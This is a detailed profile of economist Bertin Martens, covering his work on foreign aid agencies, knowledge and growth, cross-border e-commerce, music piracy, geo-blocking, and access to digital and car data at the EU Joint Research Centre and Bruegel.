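# Bertin Martens: career and research from the European Commission to Bruegel

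## Education, early career and the economics of foreign aid

Bertin Martens is an economist who worked on development aid, trade and digital markets at the European Commission and now writes about data and artificial intelligence policy at Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels. He completed his first degree in 1979. In the 1980s he studied irrigation projects for the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, and by 2001 he was publishing as an economist at the Commission. His best-known book on foreign aid came out in 2002, and he received his doctorate in 2004. He was also the Commission's deputy chief economist for trade, and then moved to its Joint Research Centre (JRC) in Seville, where he led the digital economy research programme. He worked at the JRC for more than a decade, until April 2022, according to the profile of him by ITIF, a technology policy think tank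 in Washington. He joined Bruegel in May 2022, according to the profile of him by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He is also a non-resident fellow at the Tilburg Law and Economics Centre in the Netherlands.

The Commission's trade department develops the EU's trade policy and manages trade relations with the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's *Trade and Economic Security*. The JRC is the Commission's in-house research service. Bruegel publishes research on economic policy and is funded by EU member states, companies and other institutions.

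### Early work

Martens's first degree was a Licence in economic science, the standard Belgian university degree of the time. *The cognitive mechanics of economic development and institutional change* (2004), Vrije Universiteit Brussel's notice of his doctoral defence, gives the university as the "Catholic University of Louvain". He then worked for several UN agencies and for the Commission in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Central and Eastern Europe, mostly on development aid.

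Martens's earliest studies concern the ILO's Special Public Works Programme, which gave poor rural communities jobs and income by having them build irrigation schemes and roads with labour-intensive methods (United Nations Information Centre Nepal, *Employment Generation in Irrigation Works Programmes for the People of the Hills*). *Socio-economic impact study of the bhorletar irrigation scheme* (Martens, 1986) presents a cost-benefit analysis of one such project in Nepal, covering labour costs, maintenance costs and local participation. Martens, van Dijk and van Gent (1987) examined two projects in Tanzania, at Mto wa Mbu in Arusha and Mnenia in Dodoma. The ILO then published Martens's book on both countries, *Economic development that lasts* (1989).

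In 1989 Martens published an article on the Belgian version of Hermes, a family of national economic models that the European Commission had begun building with the member states in 1981. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, each model divided a country's economy into nine production sectors and 15 kinds of consumer goods, and treated energy supply and demand in some detail so that planners could use it for energy forecasts. In 1990 he published an article on triangular food aid, in which a donor buys food in one developing country and ships it to another.

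In the mid-1990s Martens returned to economic theory, aiming, according to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel notice, to confront his operational experience with it. He did part of this research as a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and at Stanford's Institute for International Studies, where he gave a talk on EU aid in January 2002 (Stanford FSI, *The Institutional Economics of EU Foreign Aid*, 2002). The research led to two strands of work, one on aid organisations and one on knowledge and growth.

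### The institutional economics of foreign aid

During the 1990s economists compared aid volumes with growth rates and generally found no tangible effect. Craig Burnside and David Dollar qualified this in an influential World Bank paper, which found that aid did raise growth where the recipient country had good policies. That shifted much of the responsibility to recipients. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Martens, Seabright and colleagues, 2002) instead examined the organisations that deliver the money. Paul Seabright, Peter Murrell, Uwe Mummert and Martens each contributed a study built on a formal model, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom wrote the foreword.

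Martens set out the common argument in the introduction. The manuscript version, *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Martens, Mummert and colleagues, 2001), cites a finding by Dollar and Jakob Svensson on the World Bank's structural adjustment loans, which the Bank grants in return for economic reforms. About a third of these loans missed their policy targets, and in most of those cases the Bank paid out anyway, because it had earlier loans to the same countries to protect and other creditors were pressing it to pay. Borrowers learn that the lender will not enforce its conditions, so any explanation of why reforms fail should include the lender's incentives.

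The analytical tool is agency theory, the economics of delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent but cannot observe everything the agent does. Full supervision would take as much effort as doing the job oneself, so delegating would bring no gain. Two problems follow. Moral hazard occurs when the agent departs from the instructions and uses the unobserved part of the job to serve his own interests. Adverse selection occurs earlier, when the two sides make their agreement and the agent exploits information that the principal lacks, as the seller of a poor second-hand car does. Good institutional design can reduce both problems but cannot remove them.

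An official aid programme involves several stages of delegation. Taxpayers delegate to members of parliament, who delegate to an aid agency. Inside the agency, managers delegate to task managers, who hire a consultant. The consultant may also answer to a ministry in the recipient country, which answers to its own politicians. At every stage, the person doing the work may want something slightly different from the person who ordered it, so the result can be far from what taxpayers wanted.

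#### Many principals

A private company also has many principals, its shareholders, but they all want profit, whereas the principals of an aid agency want different things. In Martens and colleagues' example, one member of parliament favours road building because a construction company operates in his constituency, while another favours AIDS research because hers has a laboratory. A company can compare its options by profit, but an agency has no common measure for comparing a road with a clinic, so its principals can give it vague or even contradictory instructions. They agree on slogans such as "aid, not trade" without resolving their disagreements.

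An aid agency that tied pay to one measurable result would steer its officials towards one goal and upset the political compromise over the others, so it pays fixed salaries. Officials on fixed salaries gain nothing from taking risks, and they protect themselves with elaborate procedures. They advance their careers by being visibly competent, and superiors can see whether an official has committed and spent a budget far more easily than whether a reform has taken hold. Seabright concludes in his chapter that this biases agencies towards inputs, meaning budgets, contracts and staffing, at the expense of results. He adds that some of the bias may be rational, since managers can also use performance on input tasks to identify who has the talent for harder ones.

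The Commission was an extreme case. A national development minister has a parliamentary majority behind a single policy, but the commissioner in charge of aid faced fifteen member states and hundreds of members of the European Parliament, with no coalition to support a programme. The member states also competed to win aid contracts for their own companies. Martens rejected the usual explanation for the Commission's poor record, a shortage of staff, and argued that more staff would produce more procedures unless incentives changed.

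#### The broken feedback loop

Many public bodies have conflicting aims, but the second problem is peculiar to foreign aid. The people who use a domestic service such as a local school also pay taxes and vote, so if the school is bad, they know it and can punish the politicians responsible. The intended beneficiaries of foreign aid can observe the results, but they do not pay for it and cannot vote in the donor country. Taxpayers in the donor country pay and vote, but it is very hard for them to find out what happened to the money. Martens and colleagues call this separation between information and the power to act on it a broken feedback loop.

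The consultants and suppliers in the donor country who carry out the work know first-hand how a project went, and they can also lobby their own politicians. According to the introduction, suppliers can therefore become the ultimate beneficiaries of aid. Asking the intended beneficiaries would not be enough to restore the feedback loop, because people who receive something free may value it differently from those who pay for it, and their aims may differ from the donor's.

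The chapters by Murrell and Mummert cover the part of the chain inside the recipient country. Murrell examines a contractor on a fixed fee whose contract cannot specify everything, and who may therefore work with the recipient agency to change a project. If the agency represents broad interests in the country, the donor should welcome the changes because they fit the reform to local conditions, but if it represents a narrow group, the donor needs to monitor the project more strictly. Mummert starts after a government has formally adopted a reform. The officials who must enforce it live among the citizens it constrains, and bribes or social pressure can persuade them not to. In his model, a reform spreads once enough people gain more from complying than from defying it, because each person who complies makes it socially easier for the next to do so.

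#### Evaluation and the case of Phare

Martens's own chapter is about donors paying for evaluations to try to create feedback that does not arise by itself. He models a politician who runs an aid agency and depends on support from taxpayers, who want aid to achieve redistribution, and suppliers, who want profitable contracts. In the model, a given aid budget has an optimal share to spend on evaluation. Spending less lets suppliers get away with poor work, while each euro spent beyond that share takes more from the projects than it adds to their quality.

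The politician has reasons to miss that optimum and can do so in two ways. He can cut the share of the budget that goes to evaluation, which relieves the pressure on suppliers, or he can keep commissioning evaluations but spend less on collecting data for each one. With less data, margins of error are wider and it is harder to prove that a project has failed. The second method is politically attractive because taxpayers still receive their reports, while suppliers have little to fear from them. Which way a politician leans depends on the balance between taxpayers and suppliers among his voters. Martens and his colleagues therefore consider evaluation necessary but subject to the same moral hazard as the projects, and they expect it to have little effect unless it is fully independent of the politicians who manage the aid.

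The main EU example is Phare, the Commission's programme of technical assistance for Central and Eastern European countries. By 1999, Phare and its sister programme Tacis made up nearly a third of all the aid the Commission managed. Both concentrated on institutional reform, which is harder to evaluate than a road because a draft law or a trained official is little evidence that an institution has changed. Phare also paid for project inputs without making payment conditional on reforms, and Martens reported that evaluation studies had found weaker reform results in Phare for this reason. The candidate countries were preparing to join the EU, and the Union cared less about their general welfare than about strict adoption of its body of law. It therefore had a motive to ally itself with any local interest group that wanted the same rules.

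Other assessments from the period were more mixed. CORDIS's *Independent evaluation of PHARE and TACIS* reports fragmented effort and dispersed resources in Phare, but also rates 31% of Tacis contractors as adequate and 53% as very good or excellent. The European Commission (2000) found in its own review that the 1997 reforms to Phare were beginning to show positive results. The contractor ratings do not fit easily with a theory that predicts moral hazard among contractors. They could mean that the problem was smaller than Martens thought, or that contractors can receive good ratings even when the reform itself fails. His model also allows for evaluations too imprecise to detect failure, which makes it hard to refute with evaluation data alone.

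#### Evidence and reception

Martens and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their models. Aid agencies do not normally collect data on how individual employees divide their effort or what motivates them, and Martens and colleagues concede in the introduction that "ad hoc examples only" illustrate some of the assumptions. They present the book as a theoretical foundation for empirical work that others would have to do.

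Mary Shirley, who had spent twenty-one years at the World Bank, reviewed the book for the Independent Institute. She found the analysis blunt but fair, though the theoretical discussion sometimes frustrated her, and thought Murrell's chapter closest to her own experience. She also objected that agency theory treats an organisation as a collection of individuals who respond to incentives in the same way, when training, shared norms and teamwork shape how staff behave. This criticism is fair for the analysis of donor agencies but less so for Mummert's chapter, where social norms are central to the argument. She disagreed most sharply with Martens's suggestion that donors could solve some of their problems by relying more on non-governmental organisations. She called this very risky because nobody elects such organisations, those in poorer countries seldom have to meet reporting standards, and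 donor money can give them influence far beyond their local support.

Shirley pointed to some existing evidence in a study of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, by Ostrom and colleagues. The agency's evaluation department had hired them, which gave them unusual access. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006), an article with the same title as the book, builds on the feedback argument and reports two of the study's results. Only 2% of the Sida staff interviewed indicated that promotion depended on how their past projects had performed, and many country departments did as much as 40% of the year's spending in the last two months of the budget cycle. In earlier data on 200 structural adjustment programmes, Svensson had found no correlation between a government's willingness to reform and the share of the promised money it received.

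These findings fit the theory but do not isolate its central mechanism. Any office that fears losing its unspent budget has a reason to spend quickly at the end of the year, whether or not its beneficiaries live abroad. The promotion figure is more relevant evidence because it concerns the incentives of individual staff, which the book's models describe. Svensson wrote that there was little systematic evidence in this field and that he relied mainly on anecdotes and case studies. He also doubted that independent evaluation would be easy to arrange. Many evaluations have to begin when a project is designed, so an independent evaluator would need the power to intervene in how the aid agency plans and runs its projects. The agency also has little reason to change if nobody passes the findings on to the public.

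In a separate article, "Why do aid agencies exist?", Martens asked why donors do not simply send money to beneficiaries. He adapted the question from the economist Ronald Coase, who had asked why companies exist if people can trade directly in markets. Martens argued that aid agencies would be unnecessary if there were no transaction costs and if donors and recipients wanted the same things. Since neither is true, agencies are useful because they lower transaction costs and mediate between the two sides. They package aid in contracts that reduce donors' uncertainty about what will happen to it. The book treats conflicting preferences mostly as a source of failure, whereas the article treats them as a reason for having an agency.

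### The doctoral thesis: knowledge and specialisation

Martens defended his thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel on 14 September 2004, with M. Despontin and F. Heylighen as supervisors. In it he criticised growth theories, which usually treat knowledge as a single quantity that a country has more or less of and rarely account for who knows what.

According to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel notice's summary, the argument starts from the fact that one person can process only so much information. Everyone therefore has to choose between knowing a little about many things and knowing a lot about a few, and there is an optimal balance between the two. Specialising is worthwhile only if other people can use what the specialist knows without learning all of it themselves, since otherwise they would run into the same limit. Trade in goods and services makes this possible. For example, a patient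 who buys a medicine benefits from the chemist's knowledge without studying chemistry.

The patient cannot be sure that the medicine works, however, and some uncertainty remains after every exchange of this kind. Martens judges the quality of property rights and political institutions by the cost of reaching a deal and the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Where both are low, people can depend on strangers and specialise further. Growth therefore depends on how widely a society distributes its knowledge as well as on how much it accumulates, and obstacles to institutional reform slow growth down. The summary describes the link between good institutions and specialisation as a correlation. Cause could also run the other way, since a society of specialists has more reason to make contracts reliable.

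He had worked out some of these ideas several years earlier. His conference paper *Towards a Generalised Coase Theorem* (Martens 1996) describes a machine as a store for its designer's idea, which the designer works out once and the machine then reproduces at no further design cost. The paper also uses the economist Paul Romer's point that ideas are non-rival, meaning that many people can use them at once without using them up. Martens gave the example of Microsoft Windows. Millions of people were using the ideas in it at once, while his own registered copy could run on only one computer at a time. The non-rivalry of data became central to his later research.

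Routledge published the book version, *The Cognitive Mechanics of Economic Development and Institutional Change* (Martens, 2004). Its last part extends the theory to the state and its monopoly on violence.

### The trade post and the publication record

Little public information is available about Martens's time as deputy chief economist for trade. His Bruegel profile and his profile at CLEA, the Brussels research centre where he prepared his doctorate, list the post together with "various other assignments" at the Commission on international economic issues, but neither gives dates. The CV in his 2004 defence notice does not include the post, and he had joined the JRC by early 2012, so he probably held it between those years.

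CitEc's citation profile *Bertin Martens*, which draws on RePEc, a public database of economics research, lists no trade policy papers from that period. As of April 2025, it counted 11 articles, 54 working papers and two books, with 517 citations and an h-index of 10, meaning that ten of his works had at least ten citations each. The aid book had the most citations, with 125, followed by a 2014 article on cross-border e-commerce from his JRC years, with 76.

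The count of two books includes the 2002 and 2008 editions of the aid book but omits the ILO and Routledge books. One of the 11 articles, *The Institutional Economics of Foreign Aid*, is another economist's review of the aid book (Lensink, 2003). Of the 54 working papers, 40 belong to a single JRC series on the digital economy, the earliest of them from 2013.

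## Research on online trade and copyright at the Joint Research Centre

As a senior economist and team leader at the JRC, Martens worked on trade in online services, copyright in digital media and the economics of online platforms, according to his CLEA profile. His team's research served EU digital policy, and the Commission department in charge of that policy partly funded it. Viewed in light of his own research on aid agencies, the department was helping to pay for evidence about policies it had to defend. The papers carried a notice that their authors did not speak for the Commission, and some of the results did not suit its plans.

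When the team's working papers began to appear in 2013, the Commission wanted half of all Europeans to shop online by 2015 and 20% to buy online from another country. By 2013, 47% shopped online, but only 12% bought from another country. The Commission later made cross-border sales a central part of the Digital Single Market, its programme to remove barriers to online trade and digital services between member states. The Commission needed to estimate how much Europeans bought online from other countries and to find out why they did not buy more. Official statistics did not record these sales, so the team had to find other data, such as consumer surveys and records of web browsing.

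Martens wrote most of these papers with colleagues. RePEc lists 15 JRC working papers he co-wrote with Néstor Duch-Brown, on subjects including household appliances, geo-blocking and data. By September 2022, a few months after Martens had left, Duch-Brown was a team leader in the JRC's digital economy unit, according to the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE, 2022). Estrella Gomez-Herrera worked with Martens on e-commerce, films and e-books, and Georgios Alaveras worked with him on e-books, video on demand and geo-blocking. Luis Aguiar wrote with him about music downloading. Joel Waldfogel, an economist at the University of Minnesota, co-wrote a 2014 paper on the global music trade with Martens and Gomez-Herrera.

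### Distance and language in online trade

A shopper can visit a foreign website as easily as a domestic one, and many observers therefore expected the internet to bring about the "death of distance". Gomez-Herrera, Martens and Turlea (2013), in *The Drivers and Impediments for Cross-border e-Commerce in the EU*, tested this for physical goods, which someone still has to deliver. They used the gravity equation, the standard tool for explaining trade between countries. It takes its form from Newton's law: two countries trade more the larger their economies are, and less the farther apart they are. In symbols:

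Tᵢⱼ = α · GDPᵢ · GDPⱼ / Dᵢⱼ

Tᵢⱼ is the value of trade between countries i and j, Dᵢⱼ is the distance between their capitals, and α is a constant. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the coefficient on distance becomes an elasticity, the percentage change in trade that goes with a 1% change in distance. Gomez-Herrera and her colleagues estimated this version:

ln Tᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ ln Dᵢⱼ + ηᵢ + ηⱼ + εᵢⱼ

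The terms ηᵢ and ηⱼ are constants for the importing and the exporting country. They absorb everything specific to one country, including its GDP. The term εᵢⱼ is the part of trade that the equation does not explain. The economists then added variables for a shared language and, in some versions, for parcel prices and payment systems.

Their data came from a survey of 29,100 consumers in the 27 member states, which the firm Civic Consulting had carried out for the Commission in 2011. Respondents gave their total online spending at home and abroad over the past year and named the foreign countries they had bought from, but not the amount for each. The economists therefore assumed that all of one person's foreign purchases had the same value. To scale the sample up to whole populations, they used an estimate from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, that 10% of the population bought online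 from abroad, rather than the 32% implied by the survey. They estimated that Europeans spent about €241 billion a year on goods from online shops in the EU, €197 billion of it in their own country.

For comparison, the economists took ordinary trade statistics for the same kinds of goods and estimated the equation in three ways:

| Method | Distance, online | Distance, offline | Shared language, online | Shared language, offline |
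|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | −0.899 | −1.349 | 2.564 | 0.657 |
| Poisson, which keeps country pairs with no trade | −4.340 | −0.573 | 3.996 | 1.197 |
| Two-step, which also models whether countries trade at all | −0.771 | −1.139 | 2.073 | −0.060 |

Doubling the distance between two countries is associated with 46% less online trade and 61% less offline trade, according to the least-squares estimates. Sharing a language is associated with about 13 times as much online trade, but only about twice as much offline trade. Gomez-Herrera and colleagues attribute the language effect to differences in who trades. Most offline cross-border trade is between businesses, which can spread the cost of a translated catalogue over many large orders. Online, consumers deal with the shop directly and have to understand its website.

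The Poisson figures do not fit this account, since they show distance mattering far more online than offline. This may be because the online sample seems to include domestic sales, which the offline regression leaves out. The online Poisson regression has 729 observations, enough for every combination of 27 countries with 27, but only 702 of those are cross-border pairs. The observation counts suggest that the other two methods have the same problem. Domestic buyers and sellers live close together and share a language, so including them would exaggerate the effects of both distance and language. When the economists added a separate term for domestic sales, the least-squares coefficient for language fell to 1.505, still more than twice the offline one, but in the Poisson version both online coefficients moved close to their offline values. The fourfold rise in the importance of language is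 therefore probably too high. Better support comes from a separate study of eBay sales by Andreas Lendle and colleagues, who also found that distance mattered less online and language more.

The term for domestic sales also measures home bias, the preference for buying in one's own country. Consumers were about 16 times as likely to buy from a domestic online shop as from a foreign one. Earlier estimates for ordinary trade between EU countries ranged from about 7 to 24 times, so shopping online did not seem to make Europeans much more willing to buy abroad.

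In 2012 the Commission had proposed to improve parcel delivery and online payments, but the study found that parcel prices had no significant effect. The evidence on payments was stronger. In a simulation, a 1% increase in PayPal's market share raised cross-border trade by 4%. Even so, Gomez-Herrera and colleagues concluded that policymakers had "little regulatory margin" to increase this trade. They saw little that the EU could do about language differences, as only 36 of the 702 country pairs share a language. They instead advised retailers to offer their websites in several languages. The journal version, *The drivers and impediments for cross-border e-commerce in the EU* (Gomez-Herrera, Martens and Turlea, 2014), kept the main findings on distance and language.

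### Illegal downloading and music sales

Martens's most disputed JRC paper was about music piracy. In *Digital Music Consumption on the Internet*, Aguiar and Martens (2013) asked whether people who download music illegally buy less of it online. An illegal download displaces a sale only if the listener would otherwise have paid. It can also lead to a sale, if someone samples a song and then buys it or others by the same artist. Most earlier researchers had found that piracy reduced CD sales, though by less than one sale per download. Online shops had since begun to sell single songs, which might appeal to people who would never have paid for a whole album.

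The data came from Nielsen, a market research company that records the browsing of volunteer panels. Aguiar and Martens had a record of every click that 25,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK made during 2011. They checked 779 music websites by hand and sorted them by use, such as legal purchase, illegal downloading and legal streaming. They kept the 16,290 people who had visited at least one site of these three kinds and had complete records. About 73% of them had clicked on an illegal site and 57% on a legal shop.

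People who love music tend to do more of everything connected with it, so a simple comparison would make piracy look good for sales. Aguiar and Martens tried to remove this effect in two steps. They first controlled for visits to other music sites, such as those for lyrics and music news, as a measure of each person's interest. They then compared each person with himself or herself in different months:

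Pᵢₜ = δDᵢₜ + γSᵢₜ + controls + ξₜ + μᵢ + νᵢₜ

P, D and S are the logarithms of person i's clicks in month t on legal shops, illegal download sites and legal streaming sites. The term μᵢ stands for everything about a person that stays the same all year, ξₜ for the month, and νᵢₜ for what remains. If piracy displaced purchases, δ would be negative.

A 10% increase in clicks on illegal sites went with about 0.2% more clicks on legal shops, an elasticity of 0.022. The elasticity was zero in Spain and Italy and close to 0.04 in France and the UK. For streaming, the overall figure was 0.049. Aguiar and Martens described the downloading effect as essentially zero and concluded that people would not have bought most of the music they took illegally. However, the method cannot fully exclude the possibility that some lost sales were hidden, because a month of greater interest in music, perhaps due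 to a favourite band's new album, can increase a person's visits to both kinds of site.

IFPI, the international federation of the recording industry, rejected the study in March 2013. In a statement carried by the music news site Top40 Charts, it argued that clicks are not purchases, that 44.8% of British file-sharers bought no music at all, and that the study left out the effect of piracy on subscription and advertising-funded streaming, which brought in more than 30% of digital revenue in Europe. Will Page, Spotify's director of economics, made the same complaint about streaming. The point about file-sharers is weak because it does not show what they would have bought without piracy. The other two objections concern real gaps in the study. Aguiar and Martens measured how streaming affected purchases, but not how piracy affected streaming.

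FIMI, IFPI's Italian affiliate, made a further argument in *IFPI AFFERMA* (2013), citing research on Hadopi, the French system of warnings and penalties for file-sharers. That research found that music sales rose by 20–25% compared with other countries. Aguiar and Martens had already discussed it. It is difficult to reconcile with their result because it used actual iTunes sales and a change in the law that individual listeners did not choose.

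The most detailed academic criticism came from Parry, Vendrell-Herrero and Bustinza, in *Using data in decision-making*. They pointed out that people who agree to tracking software may download illegally on another computer. File-sharers might also visit a legal shop to find a song before taking it for free, which would produce a positive relationship between piracy and shop visits without any extra sales. Using IFPI data, they estimated that a 1% rise in piracy reduced sales by 0.082%, though they called their sample too small to be conclusive.

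Some of their other objections are less convincing. They criticised the exclusion of 8,710 people from the sample, but those who never visited a music site would have added almost nothing to a comparison of each person's behaviour between months. They also noted that illegal downloading explained only 0.15% of the variation in clicks on legal shops, which is roughly what one would expect if piracy made little difference. This figure does not support their description of the paper as evidence that piracy is good for the industry.

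Aguiar and Martens wrote that they could not draw policy conclusions for the whole industry because piracy might still reduce CD sales. Campaigners took up their statement that copyright holders should not see digital piracy as a growing concern. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, called the paper "very useful" for arguing against stricter copyright enforcement. The Motion Picture Association, which represents US film studios, considered the paper unreliable because it could not establish what sales would have been without piracy.

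Aguiar and Martens do not seem to have replied to IFPI directly. The closest thing to a reply is the journal version, *Digital music consumption on the Internet* (Aguiar and Martens, 2016). It repeats the finding of no displacement, with an elasticity of up to 0.04 in some countries, and adds that people more interested in music were more likely to combine illegal downloading with legal purchases. Journal publication also addressed a complaint by Parry and colleagues that the first version had not been peer reviewed.

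In another JRC paper, *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015), Martens's two co-authors studied how Spotify affected music sales. According to Engadget's *Spotify really does reduce music piracy, but at a cost* (2015), they found one fewer illegal download for every 47 streams and one lost song sale for every 137, which left the industry's revenue about the same. The lost sales conflict with the earlier finding that streaming was associated with slightly more purchases. Listeners' habits may have changed after 2011, or clicks on music sites may tend to rise together whatever happens to sales. Martens returned to copyright at Bruegel, where he argued for weaker protection when works are used to train AI.

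### Geo-blocking

The EU could do little about language, but it could legislate against geo-blocking, the practice of refusing or redirecting online customers because of the country they are in. Geo-blocking of films and e-books is closely tied to copyright, since a shop may hold the rights to sell a work in one country but not another. In 2015 Martens, Gomez-Herrera and Michail Batikas examined which films Netflix offered in its different EU country stores. Martens, Gomez-Herrera and Alaveras also studied how far national borders divided Amazon's e-book market and video on demand.

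In 2016, before the EU had acted, Duch-Brown and Martens estimated the economic impact of removing the restrictions for goods. In principle, this should mainly affect prices, because shoppers in an expensive country could buy from a cheaper one, and shops at home would have to take that into account.

The EU's geo-blocking regulation has applied since December 2018. It prohibits online shops from turning away customers from other member states, but does not oblige them to deliver there, and it does not cover films and other audiovisual services. In 2020 Alaveras, Duch-Brown and Martens estimated that the regulation had increased trade between EU consumers and foreign online shops anywhere in the world by 11.2% to 11.9%. When they changed the criteria for classifying a website as purely domestic, the estimated worldwide effect became larger, while the effect on trade within the EU became slightly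 weaker.

The assessment supported the Commission's policy more clearly than the gravity study had, and it suggests that the earlier paper was too pessimistic about regulation. But the increase started from a low base. A 12% rise applied to the 2011 spending estimates would still leave nearly 80% of online spending in the buyer's own country. The regulation did not cover films, and a 2022 JRC working paper by Martens, Duch-Brown and Annette Broocks evaluated the effects of lifting the restrictions on them.

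## Research on access to data and the move to Bruegel

From 2017 Martens worked increasingly on data, especially on who should be able to use data collected by others. That January the Commission had opened a public consultation on the same subject as part of the Digital Single Market. Companies were collecting large amounts of data from phones, cars and websites, and EU law gave outsiders few ways to obtain them.

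### Non-rivalry and economies of scope

Data are non-rival, like the ideas in Martens's 1996 paper, so two garages can use the same record of a car's mileage. Exclusive property rights prevent conflict over a physical good such as a spare part, but exclusive rights over data can block uses that would take nothing from the owner.

In his later work, Martens distinguishes two possible gains. Economies of scope in re-use come from using the same data for more than one purpose. Economies of scope in aggregation come from pooling different datasets, which can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single dataset.

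Suppose a car manufacturer spends €100 on collecting data from its cars (all figures are invented). The data are worth €120 to the manufacturer, €50 to an insurer and €30 to a road authority. Their total value is €120 if only the manufacturer uses them and €200 if all three do. A second manufacturer has similar data, also worth €200 when shared. If combining the two datasets reveals a fault that neither shows separately, and the pool is worth €450 rather than €400, the extra €50 is the gain from aggregation.

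The example also illustrates the main objection to sharing. If sharing the data with rival garages cut the manufacturer's benefit from €120 to €90, the manufacturer would no longer spend €100 on collecting them. The insurer and the road authority would then lose out as well. Martens's usual answer is that companies collect much of their data as a by-product of other activities, at almost no extra cost. This answer is less convincing for data that require their own expensive equipment.

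### Ownership or access

Economists usually favour clear property rights because they make trade easier. Duch-Brown, Martens and Mueller-Langer (2017), in *The economics of ownership, access and trade in digital data*, asked whether this holds for data. The EU had already created a similar right with its 1996 Database Directive, which protects even unoriginal databases for 15 years if the maker has invested substantially in them. The European Court of Justice later narrowed this right to investment in gathering existing material rather than creating new data, which excludes most sensor data. In 2005 the Commission found no evidence that the directive had significantly increased investment in databases.

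Duch-Brown and colleagues gave several reasons why companies may not need ownership rights as an incentive. A car manufacturer has reasons to collect sensor data even if it never sells them, and it can use technical means to keep others out. Many data also lose value quickly, so 15 years of protection adds little. Wolfgang Kerber, an economist at Marburg, had reached a similar view a year earlier, finding no convincing economic argument for a new exclusive right in data and considering access the more important problem (Kerber, 2016).

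Giving individuals ownership of their personal data could also backfire. Duch-Brown and colleagues cite an argument by Alessandro Acquisti and others about a monopolist that buys data from its customers. Customers who barely gain from buying the product will sell their data for almost nothing. The monopolist uses the data to tailor its prices more closely to individuals, which leaves the next group of customers barely gaining, so they sell their data too. This continues until the monopolist knows what everyone is willing to pay.

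The gains from pooling have limits too. Combining unrelated datasets brings no extra benefit, and the returns from combining related ones eventually diminish. Returns diminished very early in one study of film recommendations, but not at all in another study of online advertising. Duch-Brown and colleagues therefore treated the right balance between ownership and access as a largely empirical question and offered no policy solution.

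### Car data and independent repairers

Martens and Frank Mueller-Langer looked more closely at one market, car maintenance in the EU, which was worth more than €100 billion a year. Official dealers, who have a franchise contract with the manufacturer, serviced nearly all cars up to two years old but only about a third of those aged three to five. Independent garages were often 16–30% cheaper. EU rules allowed the franchise system on condition that independent garages could also get repair information, mainly by plugging a device into a standard diagnostic socket in the car.

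Connected cars send their data over the mobile network to a server the manufacturer controls. Martens and Mueller-Langer (2020), in *Access to Digital Car Data and Competition in Aftermarket Maintenance Services*, distinguish two kinds of access. Read access lets a garage see the car's data, which helps with the repair only once the driver has chosen that garage. Write access, as they use the term, lets someone send messages to the driver. A dealer with both can see that a car needs new brakes and make an offer before the driver has thought about where to go.

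They illustrate the effect with a Hotelling model, a standard model of competition between two sellers. Drivers are evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1, with the official dealer at 0 and the independent garage at 1. The farther a driver is from a garage, the less it suits him or her. If P₁ and P₂ are the two prices and t is the cost of being a full line's length away, the driver at point x is indifferent when:

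P₁ + tx = P₂ + t(1 − x), so x = ½ + (P₂ − P₁) / 2t

Everyone to the left of x chooses the dealer, so x is the dealer's market share. If, to use invented figures, the dealer charges €220, the independent charges €200 and t is €100, the dealer's share is 40%. With the car data, the dealer can identify drivers who might switch and offer only them a €20 discount. Its share rises to 50%, and its loyal customers still pay €220. The independent does not know whom to target, so it would have to cut its price to €180 for everyone to recover its share. The dealer can also sell premium packages to loyal customers, or use messages to steer drivers to itself when they would be better off elsewhere.

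This explains why a manufacturer might sell read access to independents but refuse them write access. Martens and Mueller-Langer cite a 2018 study which found that BMW, Mercedes and PSA were directing drivers to official dealers, even when an independent garage was much closer. They knew of no manufacturer that let independents send messages. They did not measure how much business independents had lost, and they left open the overall effect on drivers, since some drivers get a discount.

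#### Ways around the manufacturer

Martens and Mueller-Langer compared four other routes to the data:

- **The diagnostic socket.** Drivers can plug in a transmitter, but they have to pay for it, and no provider had attracted enough users to become a large platform.
- **A neutral server.** An outside company can pool data from several brands, which brings economies of scope in aggregation, but it still depends on manufacturers for the data and cannot offer write access against their wishes.
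- **An operating system in the car.** Garages could offer their own apps on it, but the manufacturer would probably control which ones drivers can install.
- **Apple's and Google's in-car systems.** Drivers want these, so manufacturers find it hard to keep them out, and the same app can work across many brands.

They considered the last route the most promising, provided drivers could transfer their data in real time. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people move their personal data to another provider, but lawmakers did not write it with continuous transfers in mind.

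Manufacturers object that outside access makes cars easier to hack, and Martens and Mueller-Langer accept that a plug-in transmitter can introduce malware. Another objection, associated with the Chicago school of economics, is that regulation is unnecessary because buyers will avoid brands with expensive servicing. Buyers would then have to foresee repair costs over as much as 15 years, which is difficult when the technology changes so quickly. Apple or Google could also replace the manufacturer as gatekeeper. In 2019 the Italian competition authority began investigating Google for refusing to allow a car-charging app by the energy company Enel on Android Auto. In February 2026 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) still described access to vehicle data as one of the most dynamic areas of dispute in car and competition law.

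### Bringing algorithms to the data

Transferring data is also less useful when the value of the data depends on other people's data. A seller that downloads its own sales record from an online marketplace learns little about the shoppers who looked at its product and bought a competitor's. Martens worked on this problem with Georgios Petropoulos of Bruegel and two US-based platform specialists, Marshall Van Alstyne and Geoffrey Parker. RePEc lists two joint papers: *Towards efficient information sharing in network markets*, which Bruegel published in 2021, a year before Martens moved there, and *Platform Competition and Information Sharing* (2023).

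They propose an "in situ" data right, under which the data stay on the platform. A user authorises another company to provide a service, that company's algorithm runs on the data inside the platform's systems, and only the result leaves. The marketplace seller could learn which products compete most closely with its own without receiving a copy of anyone's browsing history. The algorithm also works with current data in their original context, whereas a downloaded copy soon goes out of date.

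This answers part of the privacy objection, but a series of results can still reveal information about individuals, so someone has to check what leaves the system. The platform also still runs the computers its competitors depend on. It could make their access slow or awkward, as a car manufacturer can with its server, so the right would need close supervision.

### The move to Bruegel

Martens moved from the JRC to Bruegel in the spring of 2022. His RePEc entry lists his affiliation as 90% Tilburg, where he is a non-resident fellow, and 10% Bruegel. Authors set these percentages themselves, so they don't reliably show how he divides his time.

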